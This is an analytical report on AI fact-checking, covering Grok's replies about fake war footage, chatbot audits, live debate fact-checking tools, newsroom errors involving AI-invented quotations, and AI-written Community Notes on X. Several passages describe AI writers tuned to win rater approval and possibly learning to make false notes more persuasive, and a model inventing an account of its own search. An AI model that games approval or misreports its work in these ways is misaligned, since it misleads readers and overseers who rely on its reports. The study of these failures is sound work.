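Asking the same question before and after a reliable source appears is one way to separate errors of recency from other errors. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, did this with fakes and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Multiple chatbots gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its articles on the subject. The earlier errors may have been errors of recency, but the later ones can't have been, because a fact-check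 existed by then and the chatbot either didn't find it or didn't use it.

For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, collected about 130,000 posts on the conflict that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had written over four days in June 2025. The researchers sorted the posts by topic and examined a few cases closely. One was an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, presented as Tel Aviv's. Grok replied to users about it 312 times. Before X displayed a community note (a correction that volunteers write and rate), 31% of the replies wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv airport. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its first known appearance, and cited it 67 times in replies that called the video inauthentic. A few later replies still treated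 the video as real.

The 31% error rate applies to one video, not to Grok in general, and some of these errors were unrelated to recency. Grok claimed to see the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. With another fake video, of collapsing buildings, it relied on accurate reports about the conflict by CBS News, CNN and others, but these couldn't show that the footage was genuine. A hurried reviewer could easily make the same reasoning error, because the sources are reputable and their facts are correct.

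Grok's replies about the airport also contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. A user who asked only once could not have noticed this. Indicator, which runs a public dashboard of such requests, advises against trusting a single answer from Grok on fast-moving news, but cites research suggesting that Grok's assessments may improve over time.

Yet Grok could also be cautious. A post that month alleged that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel, a claim the same user had earlier posted as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that it consistently said it could not verify the claim. Other chatbots seem to have become less cautious around that time. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard found that the chatbots it tested in 2025 answered every prompt and had become more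 prone to repeat falsehoods during breaking news.

In the war that began in Iran on 28 February 2026, Grok again got some fakes wrong, but it also used the work of local fact-checkers. ASL19 found that Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, in three replies on the day before the war, 147 on its first day and 214 on its second. Several posts claimed that footage of a bombed school in Minab came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, and Grok repeatedly cited Factnameh's work tracing key footage to the school. These replies show that Grok can use a specialist's findings during a war, but ASL19 looked only at replies that mentioned Factnameh, so its count doesn't measure how often Grok does this.

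Most out-of-date answers have a cause other than how recent the news is. In a 2025 study in which the German broadcaster DW took part, an AI assistant named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him, when thousands of pages had the right answer. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, researchers put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics. But some answers presented old information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Such errors are more worrying in one respect for a live fact-checker, because nobody will publish a correction that prompts the system to look again.

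### "Is this true?" on X

Users of X often reply to a post by asking Grok whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand) covers about 1.7 million English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, between February and September 2025. The two agreed on 53% of the posts that both had rated, while on 14% one rated the claim true and the other false. If each claim has one right answer, at least one verdict in each of these conflicting pairs was wrong, so at least 7% of all verdicts on the posts rated by both were wrong. The figure could be much higher, since both assistants may be wrong about the same post.

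Renault and colleagues also compared the assistants with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that in a later version with 188 posts, Grok agreed with the professionals 57.9% of the time and they agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap nearly disappeared with more posts, which is a reason to be cautious about both results. Grok's 57.9% agreement also doesn't imply a 42% error rate, because no AI can agree with both professionals when they disagree about a post.

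Wack and Warren studied a newer sample of 36,675 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts that received a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true. They had Perplexity check a sample of the verdicts. When it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Both models may make the same mistake, so this agreement measures consistency more than accuracy. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link that a reviewer could check. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

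### How the choice of claims changes the error rate

Many audits test only false claims, often ones the auditors chose because they were spreading or because a government was promoting them. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit in which ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time and seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time. The difference arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which NewsGuard counts as a failure. This scoring makes sense for a service meant to debunk propaganda, but in a newsroom a refusal is less harmful than a false verdict. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes another test with NewsGuard, in which popular chatbots mostly rejected falsehoods spread by foreign states. The AI summaries above search results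 did worse but still rejected most of them.

An audit of false claims can't show how often a chatbot calls a true claim false. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts that people question on X are true, and the share may well be higher in ordinary debate. Suppose a chatbot accepts 24% of false claims and rejects 4% of true ones. Its error rate would be 24% in an audit of false claims, 14% if half of the claims were true, and 8% if 80% were true. In that last case, two-fifths of the errors would be true claims that the chatbot had rejected.

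Error rates also depend on whether a test counts whole answers or single statements. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in a study covered by Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A long answer has many chances to go wrong, which may partly explain why this result looks far worse than the BBC test's. If an answer makes ten separate statements and each has a 96% chance of being right, about a third of such answers will contain an error. A live fact-checker that gives one verdict on one claim would do better by this count even if it were no more accurate on each claim.

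These differences affect whether a quick review is worthwhile for a newsroom. To break even, a reviewer's catch rate must be a little over three times the false overturn rate when the error rate is 24%, but more than eleven times when it is 8%. An editor who took the error rate from an audit of hard, false claims could easily conclude that a reviewer with twenty seconds per claim would help, when the same reviewer would make the results worse on an ordinary evening's claims.

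## Records from live debates and newsrooms

An editor could run an AI fact-checker during real debates and record its errors and how the reviewer handles them, rather than rely on an error rate from an audit. A few organisations have published records of live use. Most of these records come from the people who built the system, and they rarely include a count of the errors the reviewer missed.

### Squash and the missing fact-checks

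Soon after Bill Adair started PolitiFact in 2007, readers asked to see its fact-checks pop up on live television. In *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform*, Adair (2021) describes how a team at the Duke Reporters' Lab eventually built such a system and why it wasn't ready for general use.

Squash sent the audio to Google's speech-recognition service, used a program called ClaimBuster to pick out sentences with factual claims, and compared these with a database of published fact-checks. If it found a match, a summary of the old fact-check appeared on the screen. Journalists, not Squash, had therefore written every verdict, and Squash's typical error was to attach a well-founded verdict to the wrong sentence.

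Some of the errors were absurd. When Tom Vilsack, a former governor of Iowa, spoke in 2020 about a powerful storm that had swept through the state, the transcript began "Armpit sweat through the last week". In the first test, Squash matched a remark by President Trump about men walking on the moon with a fact-check about how long it takes to get a road permit, because both contained the word "years". Adair's colleagues thought many bad matches arose because the software gave too much weight to a single word or number.

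Even a correct match could mislead viewers. Each summary stayed on screen for 15 seconds so that people could read it, and by then the candidates might have made two more claims. Viewers couldn't always tell whether "False" referred to Biden's claim or Trump's. An editor who can only approve or reject matches can't fix this, because the match and the verdict are both correct.

To catch bad matches, the team built Gardener, a tool that lets an editor pick the best of the suggested fact-checks or reject them all before anything goes on air. Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020), written by Adair and a colleague when tests had just begun, calls the early results promising but gives no numbers. The task suits a hurried reviewer because an editor can reject the road-permit match just by seeing that two short texts are about different things, without knowing whether either claim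 is true. It would take longer to notice that an old fact-check covers the right subject but the wrong year.

Gardener couldn't help when Squash found no matches, which happened often. In the last test that Adair describes, a news conference by President Biden, Squash found two matches in more than an hour. The software was working properly, but fact-checkers hadn't published enough fact-checks for it to match. Adair's colleagues estimated that Squash needed dozens of fact-checks on a single candidate, across many topics. State and local politicians had far fewer, so the team couldn't use Squash at their events.

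Suppose a speech contains 40 checkable claims, and Squash suggests 20 matches, eight of them right. A perfect editor using Gardener removes the 12 wrong ones. The catch rate is 100% and every match on screen is correct, but 32 of the 40 claims go unchecked.

In 2018 the same lab sent fact-checkers a daily email with 50 statements that ClaimBuster had picked from CNN transcripts and Twitter. Adair, Stencel and colleagues (2019) count 11 published fact-checks that came from these emails between January and August, six of them in the first several weeks, in *The human touch in automated fact-checking*. Fact-checkers said they paid less attention to the emails as the election campaign got busier, and one editor said that three-quarters of the statements were of no interest. Under pressure, they ignored ClaimBuster's suggestions rather than trusting them too much, but this was easy to do because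 nobody had to approve or reject anything before a deadline.

In a parallel project in North Carolina, a journalist chose the claims to email and explained why each might be worth checking. Fact-checkers seemed to use these emails more, but the comparison covered only about seven weeks, and the lab's staff also had more personal contact with the recipients.

### LiveFC and the 691 claims

LiveFC, whose pipeline the first section described, searches for fresh evidence, so it can give a verdict on a claim that no fact-checker has covered. This largely solves Squash's problem of empty screens, but the software now decides the verdict as well as matching claims.

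V and Setty tested the main components on 100 sentences from the production system of Factiverse, the company behind LiveFC, where Setty also works. The claim detector sorted 90% of the sentences correctly into those worth checking and those not. The verdict model was right 74% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-4. Only 38 of the sentences were claims worth checking, 26 true and 12 false. If V and Setty calculated the verdict scores on these 38, the published figures fit only one breakdown:

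| | LiveFC's verdict: supported | LiveFC's verdict: refuted |
|---|---|---|
| 26 true claims | 20 | 6 |
| 12 false claims | 4 | 8 |

LiveFC got 28 of the 38 claims right, only two more than a system that called every claim true would have. Six of its 14 "refuted" verdicts were wrong, so a reviewer with little time would have done well to check those first. With an error rate this high, even the mediocre reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct verdicts, would fix about four verdicts and spoil one or two. But 38 claims is a very small sample, and another 38 could easily have given different results.

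The Danish fact-checking organisation Tjekdet tried LiveFC during the European Parliament election of June 2024. V and Setty, who built LiveFC, report that it helped Tjekdet catch important claims that people would otherwise have missed. They do not say how many claims it caught, how many of its verdicts were wrong or how much time reviewers spent. Tjekdet may have used an early version. In an interview for Autentika's *Fact checking in the age of AI no longer just for newsrooms*, Factiverse describes building a basic live service within days of a request from a Danish fact-checking organisation, presumably Tjekdet.

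V and Setty also ran LiveFC on the first US presidential debate of 2024. It gave verdicts on 691 claims by Biden and Trump and marked 375 of them as disputed. The debate lasted about 90 minutes, so a reviewer would have received a new verdict about every eight seconds. V and Setty acknowledge that some of these claims weren't worth checking and say they removed them afterwards. A reviewer working live would also have had to filter out such claims.

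PolitiFact had checked 30 claims from the debate. LiveFC detected all 30, and its verdicts matched PolitiFact's with a weighted F1 score of 87% (a measure that balances wrong verdicts against missed ones), which corresponds to roughly four disagreements. LiveFC may have done better here than on the 38 claims because PolitiFact tends to choose prominent claims that other people have written a lot about. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how LiveFC did on the other 660 or so. The verdicts also aren't fully comparable, because PolitiFact has a "half true" rating and LiveFC has to call such a claim either supported or refuted.

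Three people with a background in automated fact-checking rated LiveFC's evidence for 20 of the debate claims on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.5 for completeness and 3.6 for usefulness. A reviewer who opened LiveFC's links would therefore often have found relevant evidence that wasn't quite enough to decide whether the claim was true.

To test their own system, RealTiCheck, Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers, who over six days judged 174 claims less than 24 hours old. When RealTiCheck called a claim supported only if at least 75% of the evidence backed it, its verdicts matched the professionals' 88% of the time. In separate benchmark tests, Arya and colleagues found that a simple majority vote among the pieces of evidence, which is LiveFC's method, often did worse than a threshold of this kind. Their study is a better guide to the AI's error rate than the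 debate comparison. But the professionals judged the claims and didn't review the AI's verdicts, so this study doesn't show how often human reviewers catch the AI's errors either.

### Forty-three changed ratings

More recently, the company Verum Signal reported in *The 2026 debates, claim by claim* (2026) that it rated 1,212 claims from 25 debates between 30 September and 28 October 2026, mostly while the debates were on air. Nearly all the debates were for state races of the kind that Squash couldn't cover. According to the company's *Live press conferences, claim by claim*, evidence usually follows a claim in under a minute.

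The company reviews flagged ratings after each debate, publishes a correction note when a rating changes, and lets anyone dispute a claim. Over the season it changed 43 ratings, or 3.5% of the total. Few other live systems publish such a figure, which readers could easily mistake for the error rate.

The number of errors corrected depends on how many somebody flagged. If 10% of the original ratings were wrong, there were about 121 errors, and review corrected at most 35% of them. If only 4% were wrong, there were about 48, and review may have corrected nearly 90%. Verum Signal could find out which estimate is closer by having someone recheck a random sample of the unflagged ratings. The changes came after the debates ended, so people who followed live saw the original ratings.

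Verum Signal selected about 48 claims per debate, compared with LiveFC's 691. The debates differ, and some of Verum Signal's coverage was partial, but most of the gap must come from how each system selects claims. With 48 claims in a 90-minute debate, a reviewer could spend almost two minutes on each, which is enough to open a source.

### Full Fact does most of the checking beforehand

Full Fact's editors handle the deadline by doing as much of the work as they can before the debate starts. *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025) describes how the charity covered the 2024 British general election. More than a dozen fact-checkers and volunteers kept a shared document of claims that politicians were likely to repeat, each with a verdict and sources. By polling day it had reached 22,785 words.

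This works because politicians seldom say anything new in a debate. Squash also relied on that repetition, but it could draw only on what other organisations had chosen to publish, whereas Full Fact can write an entry for any claim it expects to hear.

During the debate, four to ten people work in a second document. One of them enters each checkable claim in its own row, using an AI transcript. The AI tools also flag claims that look like repeats, and the team deals with these first. Several fact-checkers research the claims and add notes or verdicts. At least two editors decide which claims to write up and review the text before it is published.

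The AI's part is small but probably important. The prepared document takes about an hour and a half to read at an ordinary speed, so nobody could look through it while listening to a debate. A flag takes the fact-checker to the right entry, where a colleague has already collected the sources. If the flag is wrong, the fact-checker can see that the entry is about something else. If the AI misses a claim, the person entering claims may still write it down, because that person is following the debate and not just the alerts.

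A verdict prepared in advance can still be out of date on the night. Full Fact's two editors are a safeguard against this, but the charity does not report how often the AI flags the wrong entry or how often the editors stop a mistake.

Sometimes the team checks a new claim on the spot, usually when they know where to find the data. In 2022 Liz Truss told the Conservative party conference that she was the first prime minister to have gone to a comprehensive school. A fact-checker began contacting the schools of former prime ministers and found that Theresa May had attended hers after it became a comprehensive.

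Full Fact published more than 20 posts during the hour-long debate between Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer on 4 June 2024. Several people worked on each post, after weeks of preparation. Full Fact says it can't always find the staff for live coverage, so a smaller newsroom is unlikely to copy the whole arrangement. But it could copy the division of work, in which the AI finds an earlier fact-check and people decide whether it applies.

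### What fact-checkers want to see

The reviewer's job changes when the AI has no live deadline, as in the overnight run on 82 photographs that Caulfield described in November 2026. Caulfield had tuned the agent on a couple of hundred other items and judged the results beyond what even one person in a thousand could do. He expects every fact-checker to be supervising this kind of process by mid-2027.

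One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game together in 2004. The agent identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found an announcement that the Xbox edition would come out in June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. A person might need hours to think of checking the Xbox copies, but can confirm the discrepancy in a minute by looking at the shelf and opening the announcement.

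The agent had to reason this way because it couldn't read SynthID, an invisible watermark in images from some AI generators. Caulfield manually added a watermark check to a couple of the results, which took about thirty seconds. Caulfield warns that a human needs to validate the output. The account gives no count of wrong or unsupported results among the 82, and the person who judged them had built the agent. The examples show how good the agent's work can be, but a newsroom would also need to know how often it argues for a wrong conclusion in the same detail.

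Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, asked ten fact-checking professionals on five continents what they would need to check an AI's conclusion. Eight said the AI must give its sources. An American journalist would still click through to every source to check that it said what the AI claimed. The fact-checkers preferred primary sources, because a news article already contains somebody's interpretation. Automated systems tend to rely on news articles, Wikipedia and older fact-checks instead.

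They also wanted to know how the AI had searched, in terms a journalist would use. One gave the example of a tool reporting that it had filtered a person's tweets from the past twelve months by certain keywords. With that information, a reviewer can see what the search left out. With only the final sources, the reviewer can't tell whether the AI failed to find last week's crime report or never looked for it.

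However, a model may generate a false account of its search, and the same journalist worried about a tool "hallucinating the methodology". A developer could avoid this by having ordinary software record the queries and the pages opened. Some of the others were willing to accept an explanation that didn't match the tool's inner workings, as long as it pointed to clues they could show their readers, such as a timestamp in a suspected fake video where the speaker's lips move wrongly.

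Several fact-checkers found a confidence score alone unhelpful, and one asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. A Polish fact-checker said that "70%" alone would make him more sceptical, but that a reason would help, such as that a key report's author had often had to retract papers. A reviewer can check a reason like this. An Indian fact-checker, however, described being about half sure that an item was AI-generated and becoming more confident because the tool's confidence was high.

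When they had doubts, five of the ten compared answers from several tools or looked for a better copy of the video. This is sensible, but it takes time, and the tools may all make the same mistake.

Warren and colleagues recorded what professionals say they need, mostly for work without a live deadline. A reviewer with twenty seconds per claim cannot open every source and read a list of searches. Of the things the professionals asked for, the exact passage or video frame behind a verdict and a short reason for doubt seem the most useful in that time.

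### Errors that editors let through

People who say they would check every source don't always do it. In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of AI mistakes in the news for the trade publication Press Gazette. Most involve AI that writes or summarises rather than AI fact-checkers, but a reviewer similarly has to compare the AI's output with a source before publication.

In April 2026 the New York Times printed a quotation that Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, had never said. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as his words. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) quotes the correction, in which the newspaper blamed the reporter for not checking the tool's output. Checking it would have meant finding the quotation in a speech or a recording. A reader tried to do this the day after publication and couldn't find it, but the newspaper didn't publish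 the correction until more than two weeks later.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, made a similar mistake in February 2026. Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, gives the reporter's explanation. He was working in bed with a fever and little sleep, and wanted an AI tool to extract exact quotations from a source. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for the original words. Again, nobody checked the quotations against the source, and the man they were attributed to pointed out the error. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledges that the site had warned for years about overreliance on AI and had a written policy. The reporter covered AI, so he presumably knew the risk.

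In both cases, a text search might have exposed the error within a minute or two. The cases are therefore weak evidence about errors that are hard to find, but they show that errors can get through when nobody makes an easy check. An invented quotation also looks exactly like a real one, so a tired editor sees no reason to look it up.

The Sacramento Bee's case is closer to the work of a reviewer at a live debate, because the newspaper's owner, McClatchy, required a human review. An AI tool wrote a new version of the paper's story on sexual assault allegations against a politician. According to CJR, one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women, and the reporters behind the original article missed the error when they did that review. Catching it required comparing each statement with the notes on each woman, and it isn't known whether the reporters skipped that comparison or made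 it and overlooked the difference. CJR suggests that the extra work of checking machine-written copy may have contributed. McClatchy describes the problem as an unclear attribution, which an editor fixed shortly after publication.

These cases can't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because outsiders mainly hear about an error when it is published and somebody notices. The list leaves out errors that editors quietly removed and errors that nobody has found. Tobitt mentions that commissioning editors sometimes identify invented, AI-generated authors before publication. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a columnist only when an invoice arrived under a different name.

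A newsroom could learn more from its own drafts by saving the AI's version, the reviewed version and any later correction. It would also have to recheck some approved drafts. McClatchy said the Bee's journalists had reviewed the article and "confirmed it was factual", so a log of approvals alone would have recorded that review as a success.

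## AI-written notes on X and the volunteers who rate them

Volunteers write and rate Community Notes, which are corrections to posts on X. The system began as a small pilot in January 2021. Notes usually cite a source, and X shows the successful ones to everyone beneath the post. X also releases data on the notes, including those it never displayed, whereas newsrooms rarely publish what their reviewers rejected.

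Since 2 September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes. A developer connects an AI writer to X, which supplies it with posts that users have flagged as possibly misleading. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe the process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They stress that an AI may propose a note but only human ratings can put it on public display. Raters see a label saying that AI wrote the note.

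The AI writer acts as the fact-checker and the raters as its reviewers. Unlike an editor at a live debate, the raters normally approve or reject a note and cannot correct it. They also don't have to respond within twenty seconds, or at all. Delay still matters, because a correction does little good if it appears after most people have seen the post.

### How X counts the ratings

With a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. X's algorithm looks instead for notes that people rate as helpful even though they usually disagree with one another. It estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings. Nobody has to state their politics, but as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, the estimate closely follows the divide between left and right. The algorithm then treats each rating as a sum of parts:

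rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Only a note's helpfulness score counts towards displaying it. Suppose a "helpful" rating is worth 1 and a "not helpful" rating 0, the overall average rating is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. If everyone on the left rates a note 1 and everyone on the right rates it 0, a slant of −0.5 explains all the ratings, and the note's helpfulness score is zero. The score stays zero even if left-leaning raters outnumber the others five to one, so that 83% of the ratings are positive. A note that each side rates 0.9 on average has no slant and a helpfulness score of 0.4.

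The algorithm also pulls every note's score towards zero, so a note with few ratings can't score far from zero. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will display it, and about five before X marks it "not helpful". Other notes keep the status "needs more ratings". This name is misleading because some of these notes already have dozens of mostly positive ratings, but nearly all from one side.

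### A wrong draft that spread without approval

In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video of large crowds in Boston at one of the No Kings protests. An AI writer with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying that the video was from 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), only certain X users could see this draft, and it never won approval. But screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them. People publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. NewsGuard and the BBC found that the video did show the October protest. Zesty Walnut Grackle eventually posted a correction with a screenshot of its wrong note.

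X never displayed the note, so the approval rule worked in a narrow sense. But raters have to see a draft to judge it, and any of them can take a screenshot in which a rejected or pending draft can easily pass for an approved correction. Unlike a newsroom, which can keep its review queue private, X shows its queue to many volunteers. The AI writers also add to the queue quickly. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reports that Zesty Walnut Grackle published 1,143 notes between 1 September and mid-November.

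Raters did reject some other bad drafts. One AI writer dated an incident involving ICE, the US immigration agency, to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Another draft called Trump a private citizen. These errors were easy to catch because a rater only had to know who the president was, whereas catching the Boston error would have required finding out when the video was filmed.

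CJR reports that the Boston draft was never approved, but doesn't say whether raters voted it down. Most notes never appear, whether they are right or wrong. CJR found that well over three-quarters of the notes written since September, by people and AI alike, still had no rating decision. If a wrong note never appears, that is therefore weak evidence that somebody noticed the error.

### AI notes and human notes on the same posts

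Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. For each flagged post, one model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether to write a note. The second model rejected 29% of the posts because people were unlikely to see them as misleading, and another 7% for too little evidence. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

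X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human notes. It marked 1.12% of the AI notes and 4.13% of the human notes "not helpful". Both differences partly reflect timing, because an AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while people could write at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes stay visible for longer and collect more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. A note with fewer ratings is less likely to be either displayed or marked "not helpful".

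Li and Bakker tried to remove this effect in two ways. They first compared individual ratings while accounting for each rater's viewpoint. Raters near the political centre rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. When they divided raters into three groups, the advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

When each note's score was recalculated using only ratings from people who had rated every note on the same post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. X would have displayed slightly more of the AI notes on these scores, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Another comparison used raters who had judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post. They rated the two notes equally in 71% of pairs, favored the AI note in 15.8%, and favored the human note in 13.2%. Raters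 seem to like this AI writer's notes a little more on average, but a typical rater saw no difference.

### Why the platform-wide figures look better for AI

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a larger study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found the opposite result on display rates. It covers all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to late March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them.

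| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | AI notes marked "not helpful" | Human notes marked "not helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, all ratings | 13.07% | 18.02% | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Li and Bakker, only people who rated every note on the post | 2.40% | 1.89% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Purnell, all notes on X | 18.0% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 4.1% |

X displayed 8.9% of human notes overall, but 18% of human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer chose. This suggests that much of the AI's lead in Purnell's data comes from the choice of posts. AI writers get posts that other users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, including ones that too few raters will see. About 18% of human notes also say that a post is not misleading, a type of note that AI writers can't submit.

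Purnell also measures quality by the share of notes that X displayed among those that reached a verdict, which was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. However, only about a fifth of AI notes reached a verdict. A note that splits raters along party lines usually remains undecided and doesn't lower its writer's score. Purnell suggests that X could nearly double the number of displayed corrections by directing raters to notes by the writers with the best records. This assumes that the undecided notes would do about as well as the decided ones, which seems unlikely for notes on divisive subjects.

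Having an AI write the note saves X little time. An AI may draft a note within minutes of a false claim, but the volunteers still need hours to agree on it. In the data, the median time from a note's creation to its first verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones.

In Purnell's data, raters who disliked an AI note most often said that the post didn't need one. They gave this reason in 50.6% of negative ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of negative ratings of human notes. Li and Bakker found a similar gap, and noticed that their AI writer often treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. In both studies, raters who disliked a note called it incorrect about equally often whether an AI or a person had written it.

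### How X's own writer saves raters' attention

The most productive AI writer belongs to X. In June 2026, Miller and colleagues' Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, while using only 22% of ratings. It used about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note as all other writers combined.

The system works mainly by predicting what raters will do. The first model estimates whether a post is likely to get a note that is shown to users, based on the post's content, its author's record and how users are responding. In the largest feed, this model discards 83% of posts. Two versions of Grok then research the rest and draft notes. Miller and colleagues trained one version on what people had previously found helpful.

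Several filters then check the drafts. One estimates whether raters will approve the note, and another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third checks screenshots of the post and the cited sources. If a note says a video is old, the source must contain exactly the same footage. This filter might have stopped the Boston draft. In the largest feed, Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts in four weeks but submitted notes for only 8,981.

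If Community Writer looks at a post within 45 minutes of its publication and doesn't submit a note, it can try again 45 minutes later. By then more users may have reacted, and some may have suggested sources. This gives Community Writer a second chance at claims that were too new to check, but it seldom succeeds. In June it looked again at 14,253 posts and submitted notes for 1,117, of which only 58 got a displayed note. It can also revise an unsuccessful note after one hour and again after three hours.

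Once a note is out for rating, a deletion model checks the ratings every minute, including how many people on each side liked the note and what reasons they gave. If the model predicts with very high confidence that the note will fail, it can delete the note after three or four ratings. Otherwise it waits for at least five. This lets volunteers spend their time on notes that are more likely to succeed. Quick deletion could also limit the spread of a draft like the Boston one, but only if the first few raters object to it.

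The same model may delete a true note because the first few raters dislike its conclusion. Miller and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Deletion also lowers the number of notes that reach "not helpful" status, so that number alone makes the writer look better than it is. Miller and colleagues therefore count deleted and rejected notes together as "low quality".

They also report that 42% of the posts with a displayed note had proposed notes only from AI writers, and infer that human contributors saw the AI's note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some probably did, but others may never have seen the post. Another 30% had proposed notes only from people, so people still cover many posts that AI writers miss or leave alone.

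A few operators now account for most of the AI notes. Indicator reported in May 2026 that eight AI accounts were writing half of X's Community Notes, and said that power was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By October, Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours, had found that X ran the six dominant accounts. If those accounts use the same models and filters, they may repeat the same mistake across many posts, and raters who compare their notes won't get independent opinions.

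### What a rater's approval proves

Raters may mark a note as helpful because it is true, but also because it is clear, polite or useful. They may also reject a true note because the post was obviously a joke. Indicator examined notes on popular posts from US Election Day 2024, before AI wrote notes on X, and found that only 67% of the notes rated helpful were on posts that contained a checkable claim.

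X's entry test for AI writers covers a writer's 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. A model also predicts whether raters will think that the notes address the claim without giving an opinion. None of these checks measures accuracy directly. Once a writer is admitted, its daily limit depends on its score with raters, which is displayed notes minus rejected notes, divided by the total. A writer with a score of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

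In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young describes an independent AI writer. To catch invented or irrelevant links, he added another check, in which a model opens the cited page and compares its text with the note. X's own writer also has several checks, but nearly all of them judge a draft at least partly by its chance of approval, which affects how to interpret the approval rate.

Suppose an AI writer drafts 1,000 notes, of which 100 are false. If it submitted them all, raters would approve 600 of the 900 true notes and 10 of the false ones, so they would catch 90% of the false notes. If a filter predicted the raters' decisions perfectly, the writer would submit only the 610 notes they would approve. Raters would then catch none of the false notes they see, although the same 10 false notes would reach the public in both cases.

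The filter in this example does no harm by itself, since 1.6% of the displayed notes are false with or without it. But the 100% approval rate is no longer independent evidence that the notes are true, because the writer selected them for approval. The filter also frees up raters' time. If the writer fills that time by submitting ten times as many notes, about 100 false notes will reach the public instead of 10.

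Training an AI writer on past approvals is riskier than filtering, because it changes the drafts themselves. A false note may become more persuasive if the model learns to write in a neutral tone and cite well-known outlets. In the example, raters might then approve 30 of the 100 false notes. Training could also make notes more accurate, because raters reward good sources. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Li and Bakker had outside experts check whether the AI notes were true, so it isn't known which effect is larger.

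Li and Bakker found that AI notes cited slightly more credible outlets than human notes did, among the links they could match to a database of ratings. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI can cite accurate reports from good outlets and still draw a conclusion they don't support, as Grok did in its replies about fake war footage.

### True notes that raters never approved

The rating system can also keep true notes from the public. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts claimed that a ballot update of 24,000 votes included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. The Associated Press feed had added the votes in two steps, 60 seconds apart, and somebody took a screenshot between them. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two steps, more than either of his main rivals. A federal prosecutor in the Trump administration reviewed the county's records and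 said the claim was false.

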